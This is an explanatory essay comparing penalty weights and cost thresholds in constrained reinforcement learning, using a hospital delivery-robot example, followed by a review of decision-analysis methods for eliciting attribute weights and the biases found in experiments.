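# Trade-off Weights and Acceptable Thresholds: What Decision Analysis Knows About Eliciting Them, and What It Predicts for Safe Reinforcement Learning

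## What does a weight tell a system, and what does a threshold tell it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and over many attempts the system learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with systems that could do damage in the process, such as a car that could hit a pedestrian or a controller that could overload a power line. Designers usually keep a second running total, called the cost, which goes up whenever something harmful happens. They then need somebody to supply a number that determines how the cost should count.

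A weight sets how much reward one unit of harm is worth, and a threshold sets how much harm is acceptable. Many researchers in safe reinforcement learning think people can supply a threshold more easily than a weight. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several good and bad features, have studied for decades how people give both kinds of number.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, illustrates the claim with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate. OpenAI wrote, "We pick outcomes,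 and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs." *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) likewise calls the constrained problem "often considerably simpler" to specify. A 2024 review of the field's constraint formulations by Wachi, Shen and Sui describes the approach as prevalent.

The argument starts from the form of the two problems and draws a conclusion about the person who has to supply the weight or threshold, so this section begins with that form. The argument does not rest on measurements of people giving these numbers.

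### The two objectives

A policy is a rule for how the system acts in each situation, possibly with some randomness. J_r(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_c(π) is the total cost it incurs on average.

Decision analysts have a standard way to combine several attributes into one score, the additive value function:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is option x's level on attribute i. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score, usually 0 for the worst level under consideration and 1 for the best. The attribute's weight is wᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. Adding the weighted scores makes sense only if the worth of a change in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others.

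The penalised objective in reinforcement learning is a simple case with two attributes:

maximise J_r(π) − λ·J_c(π)

The penalty coefficient λ is an exchange rate between reward and cost. Reward has a weight of 1, and both attributes count in proportion to their amounts, so one unit of cost cancels λ units of reward.

The constrained objective belongs to a model called the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

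maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper that introduced Safety Gym, describes the cost limit d as a setting that a human selects.

Setting a limit does not remove the need for a weight. Many algorithms solve the constrained problem through its Lagrangian, J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d), which is the penalised objective plus a constant. The designer doesn't have to state the weight λ, because a computer can search for it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), for instance, adjusts λ during training until the policy meets the limit.

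### Four policies for a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital can run its delivery robot under any of four policies. The table gives each policy's average weekly deliveries and collisions, and its penalised score at three values of λ.

| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 5 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 4 | 86 | 70 | 50 |
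| C | 70 | 1 | 69 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 76 | 3 | 73 | 61 | 46 |

Moving from A to B gives up 10 deliveries and avoids 6 collisions, so B beats A once a collision is worth more than 10/6 = 1.67 deliveries. Moving from B to C gives up 20 deliveries and avoids 3 collisions, so C beats B once a collision is worth more than 20/3 = 6.67 deliveries. Any λ between 1.67 and 6.67 makes B the best policy, and any larger λ makes C the best.

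No value of λ makes D the best policy. D beats B only if λ is above 14, because it makes 14 fewer deliveries and has one fewer collision. D beats C only if λ is below 3, because it makes 6 more deliveries but has 2 more collisions. Yet no other single policy on the list makes at least as many deliveries as D with no more collisions. If the hospital sets a limit of 3 collisions and the robot has to stick to one policy, D is the best choice, because A and B exceed the limit and C makes fewer deliveries.

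So a limit can select some policies that no weight can, because a weighted sum reaches only the outer edge of the trade-off curve. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this point in *Position* when arguing against fixed penalties. But the best policy for any λ is also the best one available under a limit set at exactly that policy's number of collisions. With λ = 5 the robot runs B, which is also the best policy under a limit of 4. Operations researchers have known this since *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), which calls the use of multipliers "fail-safe" because any solution they find is a true solution, though they may not find one for the limit the user had in mind.

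### When a weight and a limit lead to the same policy

The hospital could also let the robot mix policies. Each Monday the robot would pick B with probability two thirds and C with probability one third. Over many weeks it would average 83.3 deliveries (two thirds of 90 plus one third of 70) and 3 collisions (two thirds of 4 plus one third of 1) a week. This meets the limit on average and beats D by more than seven deliveries a week.

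If the limit rises from 3 to 3.3 collisions, the robot can run B in an extra tenth of the weeks and make 2 more deliveries. That is a gain of 6.67 deliveries per extra collision allowed. This rate is the shadow price of the limit, and it equals the λ at which B and C tie. The shadow price changes with the limit, falling to 1.67 between 4 and 10 collisions, where the best mixture combines A with B. Without mixing, there is no steady rate, because raising the limit from 3 to 3.9 gains nothing and raising it from 3.9 to 4 gains 14 deliveries.

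Paternain and colleagues proved the general result behind this arithmetic. For each λ, there is a highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. With the limit at 3, the robot's highest value is 85 for λ = 5, 90 for λ = 10, and 83.3 for λ = 6.67, which is the minimum over all λ. The best mixture of policies earns exactly this minimum, so the difference between the two, called the duality gap, is zero. If the robot may not mix policies, the best it can do under the limit is D's 76, which leaves a gap of 7.3. The theorem covers any problem with bounded rewards in which some policy stays strictly within the limits. The proof relies on mixing. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares of time on each combination of state and action are an average of theirs. The curve of the best attainable reward against the limit therefore has no dents like the one where D sits.

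Later work has extended the result. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves it for a broad class of finite problems in which reward and cost are measured as long-run averages, assuming only that some policy meets the limit. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) deals with policies that may not randomise. The usual proof fails for them, and the paper recovers a zero gap only under an extra assumption, roughly that the system moves at random over so many states that the probability of landing in any particular one is zero. A choice among four fixed policies does not satisfy that assumption, and D's gap remains.

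Even where mixing is possible, giving a system the shadow price does not guarantee the same behaviour as giving it the limit. At λ = 6.67, policy B, policy C and every mixture of the two score 63.3, so a robot given only λ has no reason to prefer the mixture with 3 collisions to plain B with 4. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Once Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice expects to break even whatever she does, but only the even mixture protects her if Bob changes his play. The right multiplier likewise leaves many policies tied, most of which miss the target.

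Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small, realistic example in which the difference between weights and thresholds matters. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time watching one region, at least a third watching another, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can do this by tossing a fair coin at every move. No fixed set of weights on time in the three places can ensure that the agent learns to do this, because an agent that maximises the weighted sum can always do at least as well by neglecting one of the regions. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove more generally that goals in a family that includes constrained problems cannot be expressed as a single reward that stays fixed over time.

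The conditions for agreement are therefore fairly narrow. A weight and a limit lead to the same policy if that policy lies on the outer edge of what is attainable, its cost equals the limit, and the weight makes it the only optimal policy. B meets these conditions with a limit of 4 and any λ strictly between 1.67 and 6.67, but no weight gives the same policy as a limit of 3.

Mixing also has a drawback that the averages hide. The robot that averages 3 collisions runs B, which averages 4, in two weeks out of three. A hospital that meant "no more than three in any week" would not accept this, but it could not express that limit in a standard CMDP, which limits only the expected total. Ray and colleagues mention other formulations that limit the probability that the total passes some level, limit the average of the worst outcomes, or set a separate limit for every state. *Constrained MDPs and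 the reward hypothesis* adds the practical worry that randomised behaviour is hard to explain and hard to answer for, whether on a website or in a self-driving car. But the best non-random policy can be far worse than the best random one, and even finding out whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

A penalty can also reproduce a limit if it applies only to the excess. With a penalty of w for each collision beyond the third, D wins once w is above 14. At w = 15 it scores 76, against 75 for B and 70 for C. If the robot may mix, any w above the shadow price of 6.67 yields the mixture with 3 collisions. *CSPO* (2026) explains, however, that a penalty that grows with the square of the excess generally matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. With a coefficient of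 10, this squared penalty would leave the mixing robot at about 3.3 collisions. All of these schemes need the limit as an input, so someone still has to choose it.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured this effect in simulated buildings. Their controller predicts each zone's temperature five minutes ahead and picks the cheapest heating and cooling. One version must keep every zone within its comfort band whenever possible, while the other adds a penalty for each degree outside the band. On 30 training scenarios, penalty weights of 10,000 and 100,000 gave results within 0.2% of the hard limit. At 3,000, the loss of comfort was about six times as large, for a 3% saving in energy and carbon, and at 1,000 the controller almost stopped maintaining comfort.

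The shadow price explains the pattern. One unit of lost comfort saved about 0.15 units of weighted energy and carbon, while the official score of the competition that supplied the buildings penalizes that loss by 0.6. The score therefore valued comfort at about four times the savings from giving it up, so the hard limit on comfort lost nothing. When Chen and colleagues re-scored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006, a suitable penalty beat the hard limit by 28%, so a hard limit is a poor choice for someone who cares that little about comfort.

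### What a person has to know

Suppose a ward manager thinks a collision is as bad as five missed deliveries. She can say so before anyone has built a robot, because her λ of 5 describes what she cares about and doesn't depend on which policies are possible.

Suppose the robot moves to a building with wide corridors, where every policy makes the same deliveries with 40% of the collisions. A now has 4 collisions, B has 1.6, D has 1.2 and C has 0.4. At λ = 5, B still scores highest, with 82 points to A's 80. If the manager had instead set a limit of 4 collisions, because that looked like a sensible balance in the old building, A would meet it in the new one. A makes the most deliveries, so the robot would run a policy she likes less than B. In a crowded building with five times the original collisions, no policy meets a limit of 4, while at λ = 5 the robot runs C.

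To choose a limit that strikes a good balance, the manager therefore has to estimate how many deliveries the system could make at each level of collisions. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) concede in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such limits can be hard to set by intuition, and mention researchers who first trained a system without limits to see what constraint costs to expect.

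Some limits, though, do not come from comparing deliveries with collisions. The hospital's insurer may allow one collision a week, or the manager may believe that patients are owed that level of safety. Such a limit should not change when the corridors get wider, and she can state it without knowing which policies are available. If no policy can meet it, she learns that the robot should not run in that building. Ray and colleagues give a related reason for preferring limits. Safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured hazard no longer makes the system usefully safer.

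A person who starts from a duty needs to know more to set a weight than to set a threshold. If she wants at most 4 collisions, any λ above 1.67 will do in the first building, but no λ will do in the crowded one. Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties because a designer cannot work out the correct trade-off from the desired level of safety, and check it, before running the learning algorithm. The coefficients that work depend on how the environment responds to actions, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note is assumed to be unknown in reinforcement learning. The heating study shows the effect of a wrong guess. The best penalty on the training scenarios was 10,000. On 48 buildings the controller had not seen, the same penalty scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, with no difference in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore, because the shadow price varied with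 the building and the climate.

The manager's weight carried over from building to building, but the heating weight did not, because it stood in for a requirement rather than expressing anyone's preference. Chen and colleagues picked the value that scored best on the training scenarios. People need to know what options are available when the number the designer asks for doesn't match what they have in mind. This happens when someone thinking of an exchange rate is asked for a limit, or when someone thinking of a duty is asked for a weight. Much of the argument in reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that people have duties in mind. That may well be right for collisions with patients, but it is less obvious for energy use or passenger comfort.

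A single exchange rate λ describes the manager's preferences only if she thinks every collision is equally bad. She may instead think that the tenth collision in a week is much worse than the second, or that collisions hardly matter when there is fewer than one a week.

The other qualification is that the weights in an additive value function depend on the menu even when the exchange rate stays the same, because the scores run from 0 to 1 over the range of outcomes on that menu. In the first building, deliveries vary by 30 and collisions by 9, so an exchange rate of 5 corresponds to weights of 0.4 on deliveries and 0.6 on collisions. In the building with wide corridors, collisions vary by only 3.6. The manager's preferences have not changed, but the same exchange rate now corresponds to a weight of 0.375 on collisions.

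### Four senses of "easier"

Researchers who write that limits are easier to specify could mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

They could mean that people answer more quickly and with less effort. A manager can probably say "three a week" in seconds, but she may find the question "how many deliveries is a collision worth?" odd or even distasteful. Response times and difficulty ratings would show whether this is true, though a quick answer may still be a guess.

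They could mean that the answers are more consistent, so that she gives the same number next month or when the question is worded differently. But consistency is not enough, because the same news should change some of her numbers and not others. If she learns that the corridors are wider, she should keep her exchange rate and her duties but revise any limit she chose to strike a balance. If she says "three" for every building, she may have a firm duty, or she may not have thought about the building.

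A third meaning is that the resulting policy comes closer to what the person wants. This meaning probably matters most, and it is also the hardest to test, because testing it requires an independent way to find out what she wants, such as showing her all four policies and letting her choose. In the robot example, if her true exchange rate is 5, she can misstate it as 2 or as 6.5 and still get B. Under a one-policy rule, any limit from 4 up to just below 10 also gets her B. If she sets the limit at 3, she gets D, which at her true exchange rate is worse than B by the equivalent of 9 deliveries a week. But if what she truly wants is never to exceed an average of 3 collisions, then a λ of 5 gets her B, which breaks her rule.

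Finally, a threshold can be easier for other people to check than a weight. An inspector with a limit of 3 collisions a week and a year of collision records can say whether the robot complied. If she has a λ of 5 instead, she can conclude very little from the same records, since that weight is compatible with any number of collisions, depending on what was attainable. Ramirez and colleagues rest part of their case on the fact that others can test and dispute a stated level. This advantage holds even if the person who set the limit found it hard to choose and chose badly, but it shrinks when the limit applies only to an average. If the limit is an expected total of 3 a week, four collisions in one week do not show that the robot has broken it, and the inspector would need many weeks of records to distinguish an average of 3 from one of 3.5.

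## How do analysts elicit weights, and do their methods agree?

The ward manager knew that a collision is as bad as five missed deliveries. Most people have no such number ready, so decision analysts work it out from their answers to other questions. The methods for doing this all produce weights for the additive value function, and in theory a person's weights should be the same whichever method the analyst uses. In experiments they usually differ, although the different weights often favour the same option.

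The robot example needs a third attribute to show the methods properly, so suppose the robot sometimes gets stuck and a nurse has to free it. Among the options the hospital is considering, deliveries range from 70 to 100 a week, collisions from 10 down to 1, and lost nursing time from 5 hours down to none. The manager would still give up five deliveries to avoid one collision, and she would give up three to save an hour of nursing time. Both rates hold across the whole range. Cutting collisions from 10 to 1 is then worth 45 deliveries to her, the full improvement in deliveries is worth 30, and the full saving of nursing time is worth 15. Dividing each value by the total of 90 gives her true weights of 0.5 for collisions, 0.333 for deliveries and 0.167 for nursing time.

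### Seven ways of asking

In direct rating, the analyst asks for a number that reflects how important each attribute is, or gives the person 100 points to divide among them (point allocation). But "important" has no fixed meaning, and the additive formula needs weights proportional to the value of a unit change in each attribute's score, as *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980) points out. If the question leaves out the range, nothing connects the answer to the nine collisions or the 30 deliveries at stake. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, call such questions meaningless, say they refuse to answer them, and are baffled that other people can. They also report that people barely adjust these importance weights when the range changes.

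In SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, the person ranks the attributes, gives 10 points to the least important, and works upwards, so that an attribute twice as important gets 20. In the original version, people judged importance in general, while later versions tie the judgment to the range. The manager would give 10 points to nursing time, 20 to deliveries and 30 to collisions, which reproduces her true weights exactly. A shortcut called SMARTER uses a formula to compute the weights from the ranking alone, so the weights for three attributes are always 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111.

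In swing weighting, the analyst describes an imaginary robot that is as bad as possible on every attribute, with 70 deliveries, 10 collisions and 5 lost hours of nursing time, and asks which attribute the manager would most like to move to its best level. She picks collisions, which get 100 points. She picks deliveries next and rates that improvement against the one in collisions. The exact answer is 67, but people like round numbers, so suppose she says 70, and 30 for nursing time instead of 33. The points add up to 200, so the weights are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. To recover an exchange rate, the analyst divides each weight by its attribute's range. A collision is worth 0.50/9 and a delivery 0.35/30, so one collision equals about 4.8 deliveries, which is slightly off because she rounded her points.

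In the trade-off method, nobody hands out points. The analyst describes two imaginary robots that differ on two attributes and asks the manager to adjust one of them until she has no preference. One robot makes 100 deliveries and has 10 collisions. The other makes only 70 deliveries. How few collisions would it need to be just as good? At five deliveries per collision, the 30 missing deliveries are worth 6 collisions, so she says 4. Both robots lose 5 hours of nursing time, so that attribute drops out, and the equation is

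w(deliveries) × 1 = w(collisions) × v(4 collisions)

The score for 4 collisions is (10 − 4)/9 = 0.667, so deliveries weigh 0.667 times as much as collisions. She also decides that saving all 5 hours of nursing time is as good as cutting collisions from 10 to 7, so nursing time weighs 0.333 times as much as collisions. The weights must sum to 1, so they are 0.5 for collisions, 0.333 for deliveries and 0.167 for nursing time.

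Unlike swing weighting, the trade-off method therefore requires the analyst to know the shape of the value function before calculating weights. The figure of 0.667 comes from a straight-line scale for collisions. If the manager cared more about going from 10 collisions to 7 than from 4 to 1, the same answer of 4 would imply a different weight.

Pricing out values each improvement in money. The manager might say that the full improvement in collisions is worth €900 a week to the hospital, that in deliveries €600 and that in nursing time €300. Dividing each amount by the total gives the weights.

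In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the person compares every pair of attributes and says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 3 means "slightly more important", 5 "strongly" and 9 "extremely". The answers are rarely fully consistent. The manager might call collisions slightly more important than deliveries, deliveries slightly more important than nursing time, and collisions strongly more important than nursing time. The first two answers are 3s, which together imply a 9 for the third, but the manager gave a 5. The software resolves the conflict by computing the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which works as a kind of average. The resulting weights are 0.637 for collisions, 0.258 for deliveries and 0.105 for nursing time. Vargas notes in *Comparison of Three Multicriteria Decision Making Theories* that AHP, unlike value theory, does not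 assume rank preservation, the principle that adding an option should leave the order of the others unchanged.

The best-worst method needs fewer comparisons. The person names the most and least important attributes (the "best" and "worst"), then scores the best against each of the others and each of the others against the worst, again from 1 to 9. Suppose the manager scores collisions 2 against deliveries and 3 against nursing time, and deliveries 2 against nursing time. These scores also conflict, because collisions would have to score 2 × 2 = 4 against nursing time, not 3. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) uses a version in which a computer finds the weights that make the largest mismatch as small as possible. Here they are 0.542 for collisions, 0.292 for deliveries and 0.167 for nursing time.

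| Method | The manager's answers | Collisions | Deliveries | Nursing time | Deliveries per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30, 20, 10 points | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| SMARTER | rank order only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 7.3 |
| Swing | 100, 70, 30 points | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 4.8 |
| Trade-off | 4 collisions, 7 collisions | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| Pricing out | €900, €600, €300 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
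| AHP, 1-to-9 scale | slightly, slightly, strongly | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 8.2 |
| AHP, balanced scale | slightly, slightly, strongly | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Best-worst | 2, 3, 2 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 6.2 |

These answers are invented, but each is a fair attempt to express the same preferences. The two AHP rows use the same words, but Ahti Salo and Raimo Hämäläinen's "balanced" scale counts "slightly" as 1.5 and "strongly" as 2.33. That change alone lowers the value of a collision from 8.2 deliveries to 5.1. If the four policies from the previous section lose the same amount of nursing time, policy B is best up to 6.67 deliveries per collision, so the robot would run C under the weights from SMARTER or the ordinary AHP.

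### The same people, several methods

In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 subjects weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States using swing weighting, the trade-off method, pricing out and a ratio method much like SMART. They assessed the methods on three separate tests of quality, and no method did well on all of them.

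The trade-off method had the worst internal consistency, meaning agreement between a subject's numbers and the same subject's rankings within one method. Agreement between methods was fair for the ratio and swing methods, and pricing out was the outlier. Pricing out had the best external validity, meaning agreement with the weights given by managers at the Department of Energy, the agency responsible for the sites. The ratio and swing methods had problems with external validity serious enough for Borcherding and colleagues to doubt their usefulness.

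So the methods that people used most consistently were not the ones that brought their weights closest to the managers'. How much this counts against those methods is debatable, because a subject who disagreed with the Department of Energy may still have reported her own values accurately. But the result shows that consistency and agreement between two methods are weak evidence of accuracy. People assign points in both the ratio and swing methods, so the two can agree because they share an error. The study recommended improving the trade-off method by having an analyst work through inconsistencies with the person, and using it together with pricing out.

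In a larger experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997, *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*) recruited 407 people over the internet, most of them students. Each thought of three jobs or careers that were realistic for them, chose two to five attributes, and rated the jobs. They then weighted the attributes by direct rating, SMART, swing, trade-off and one of four versions of AHP, in random order.

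All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the subjects and gave the same complete ranking for 56%. The weights agreed less. With direct rating, swing and trade-off, subjects on average gave their most important attribute 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the next one. This ratio was slightly higher with SMART, nearly 4 with AHP on the ordinary scale, and a little over 2 with AHP on the balanced scale.

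Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think these gaps arise because people pick their answers from a short list of convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of subjects used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did. With AHP, people chose each phrase about as often when "slightly" stood for 3 as when it stood for 1.5, so they were probably responding to the words and ignoring the numbers. A person who gives two attributes 100 and 80 may give three attributes 100, 80 and 50, which raises the ratio of largest to smallest from 1.25 to 2 simply because the list is longer.

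The trade-off answers were no more consistent than AHP answers on the balanced scale. On an index from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (compatible with any weights), they averaged 0.15 with three attributes and 0.29 with five. Of 373 people, 36 were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had declared the attributes equally important. Another 35 made adjustments which implied that an attribute they had chosen themselves had no value. An example would be judging a job with the highest salary and the worst career prospects to be no better than a job with the worst of both. The task may explain some of this, since the trade-off method requires people to imagine fine gradations of things like job security. The subjects also had no analyst to point out contradictions.

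People also could not tell which method had served them best. When they saw the final scores, they were about equally satisfied with the results of every method.

People may not follow the swing procedure when no analyst guides them. *Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making* (2020) reports a feasibility study in which 298 people from the Paris region answered an online swing survey about future wastewater systems. Only 12% followed the procedure. Their weights differed significantly from those of the other participants, and most participants reported being unsure of their answers. Survey results labeled "swing weights" may therefore come mostly from people who didn't follow the procedure.

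### What pushes the numbers around

Weights can shift for many reasons unrelated to what a person wants, as Weber and Borcherding (1993) documented in a survey of the research, *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*. One of the best established is how the analyst divides up the attributes. Suppose the manager has given swing points of 100, 70 and 30, with the 100 going to collisions, and the analyst then splits collisions into collisions with people and collisions with equipment. The manager's concern about collisions hasn't changed, so the two parts together should still get half the weight. But if she starts again at 100 and scores in multiples of ten, she might say 100, 80, 70 and 30, which gives collisions 64% of the weight.

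Researchers call this splitting bias. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, found five experimental studies of the bias, and all five detected it. It has appeared even when experimenters told people to avoid it.

However, Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, pointed out that the early experimenters drew conclusions about individuals from group averages. If half a group gives an attribute a weight of 0.6 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.35, close to an equal share among three attributes, although nobody gave it an equal share. Splitting an attribute can then raise its average weight through arithmetic alone. But in a further experiment in the thesis, individual subjects' weights shifted too. Pöyhönen attributes this and several other biases to analysts dividing people's numbers by their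 total as if they were real measurements, when the numbers express little more than a ranking. In another experiment in the thesis, people who understood the method better showed less bias.

A related tendency is to give all attributes similar weights, which researchers call equalising bias. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five methods on 146 university students choosing a form of public transport. They found less equalising with AHP and the best-worst method than with point allocation, SMART and swing. Grouping the attributes also reduced it. But AHP and the best-worst method both use the 1-to-9 scale, which the internet experiment had already shown increases the differences between weights, so less equal weights are not necessarily closer to what the person thinks.

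The starting number also matters, because people tend to stay too close to it, an effect known as anchoring. SMART starts at 10 and swing at 100, so a first step of ten points doubles a weight in SMART but reduces it by only a tenth in swing. A person who takes small steps should therefore produce more unequal weights with SMART. Rezaei and colleagues (2022) found this pattern among 146 students in Tehran who were choosing between bus, rapid bus, taxi and metro. The most important attribute averaged 0.420 with SMART and 0.362 with swing, while the least important averaged 0.068 with SMART and 0.128 with swing.

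These averages cover only the 108 of 146 subjects who had the same most and least important attributes under both methods. Extending this requirement to the best-worst method left 84. More than four in ten subjects therefore changed their most or least important attribute across the three methods, so the published differences understate how much subjects' answers varied.

For those 84 students, the best-worst method gave the top attribute a weight of 0.555, far more than SMART or swing. Rezaei and colleagues take this as a sign that the method's two opposite starting points cancel out the anchoring. Their case rests partly on an earlier task with known answers, in which SMART and swing both overstated small quantities and understated large ones. That result supports the direction of the correction but doesn't show that 0.555 is accurate, because nobody knows the students' true weights and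 the 1-to-9 scale alone could produce the same spread.

Anchoring, or something very like it, also affects the trade-off method, in which people assign no points. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked people to choose an apartment by its rent, commute and distance to the shops. In one set of questions, people improved their most important attribute until the change was worth as much to them as a full improvement in another. In the other set, they improved each attribute until the change was worth as much as a full improvement in the least important one. A consistent person's answers would give the same weights in both sets.

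One participant's answers were inconsistent. This person valued shortening the commute from 15 to 5 km as much as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000. They valued having shops 100 m away instead of 500 m as much as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,200, and also as much as shortening the commute from 15 to 10 km. Given their value functions, the commute weighed 0.417 times as much as rent, and the shops weighed half as much as the commute. Those two ratios imply that the shops weighed 0.208 times as much as rent, but the direct comparison gave 0.25. The commute's weight was 0.250 or 0.286, depending on which answers the analyst used.

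Across 336 participants, the middle attribute's weight averaged 0.272 when people answered in units of the most important attribute and 0.331 when they answered the other questions. The gap was far larger for some individuals, up to 0.66. Sun and colleagues had already removed the less careful respondents, 68 of the 404 who finished, because they gave answers outside the allowed range or repeated the same value throughout.

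Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring. People start from an attribute's worst level and stop adjusting too soon, so a small improvement in that attribute looks sufficient, which inflates its weight. But another well-known bias predicts the same pattern, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Combining both sets of questions gave weights in between.

That other bias is scale compatibility, in which people give extra weight to whichever attribute they have to answer in. Suppose the manager considers a collision as bad as losing 5 deliveries. If the analyst asks how many collisions are as bad as losing 30 deliveries, she may say 5 instead of 6, which makes a collision worth 6 deliveries. If the analyst asks how many deliveries she would give up to avoid 6 collisions, she may say 25 instead of 30, which makes a collision worth only 4.2. Delquié (1993), in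 *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes*, studied this dependence on the form of the answer as a source of preference reversals, in which the same person favours different options under different questions. *Bi-Matching* (1997) proposes having people adjust both attributes at once, so that neither is singled out as the answer. A simpler check is to ask the question both ways and compare the trade-offs.

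The gap between choosing and adjusting can be much larger. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic tested this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) with two road safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other 570 casualties at $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose took the safer programme, which meant paying roughly $600,000 for each additional casualty avoided. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Almost all of their answers implied that the cheaper programme was better.

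This is the prominence effect. When people choose, they tend to pick the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, a choice that is easy to justify. When they fill in a number, they pay more attention to the size of the differences. An analyst who infers weights from choices will therefore tend to find a higher weight on safety than one who uses the trade-off method. It isn't obvious which result reflects the person's real view. Somebody who chooses the safer programme may not have thought about the cost, or may have a conviction about human life that a number doesn't capture.

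### Do these biases appear in real decisions?

Most of this evidence comes from students who had no stake in the outcome. Marttunen and colleagues therefore collected 61 real applications in environmental and energy planning, with 230 sets of weights from individuals or groups. Nearly all the applications used hierarchical weighting, in which people first weight broad objectives, such as the environment and the economy, and then divide each weight among more specific ones.

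If people pay too little attention to how many specific objectives a broad one contains, objectives in large groups should get too little weight. Consistent with this, in 71% of 103 sets of weights from the applications, the average objective in the smallest group got more weight than the average objective in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the groups' total weights were close to equal, so an objective that shared its group with three others got about a quarter of the weight of one that was alone in its group. Marttunen and colleagues call this asymmetry bias. It is related to splitting bias but works in the opposite direction. Dividing an objective raises its total weight when people weight everything in one list, but lowers the weight of each part when they weight the groups first.

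This evidence comes from existing projects, so it can't rule out the harmless explanation that planners give an objective its own group because it matters more. But in 17 of the 20 cases where the single heaviest objective was outside the heaviest group, it was in the smallest group. Group size therefore seems to have some effect of its own.

Only 5% of the sets of weights for the broad objectives were close to equal, and the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. This is some evidence against the equalising bias, but the test would miss people who only shifted their weights towards equality. Someone whose true weights are 0.7 and 0.1, for example, might report 0.43 and 0.15, which are much closer together but still far from equal.

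### When rough weights are good enough

A defender of weights can accept most of these findings and reply that small errors in them seldom change the decision. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic argument in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A formula that gives equal weight to several indicators often predicts an outcome, such as a student's grades, better than experts do. Even random weights do well if they have the right sign. Choosing the right indicators and adding them up consistently matters most.

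Some of the weighting experiments also found that different methods lead to similar choices. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982) found that the methods it compared gave different weights but ranked the options similarly. In the internet experiment, SMARTER weights, which use only the ranking of the attributes, picked the same job as swing weights for 77% of people. With three jobs to choose from, the two methods would agree by chance for a third of people.

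In Morton and Fasolo's example of a choice between five London flats, one flat does fairly well on every criterion, so it stays the best choice across a wide range of weights. Their swing weights are 0.38 for cost, 0.32 for closeness to work, 0.19 for space and 0.11 for character. With these weights, the flat scores 65 and the runner-up 56. With equal weights, it still wins by 71 to 66. The weight on cost could rise to about 0.49, with the others shrinking in proportion, before a cheaper and larger flat overtook it.

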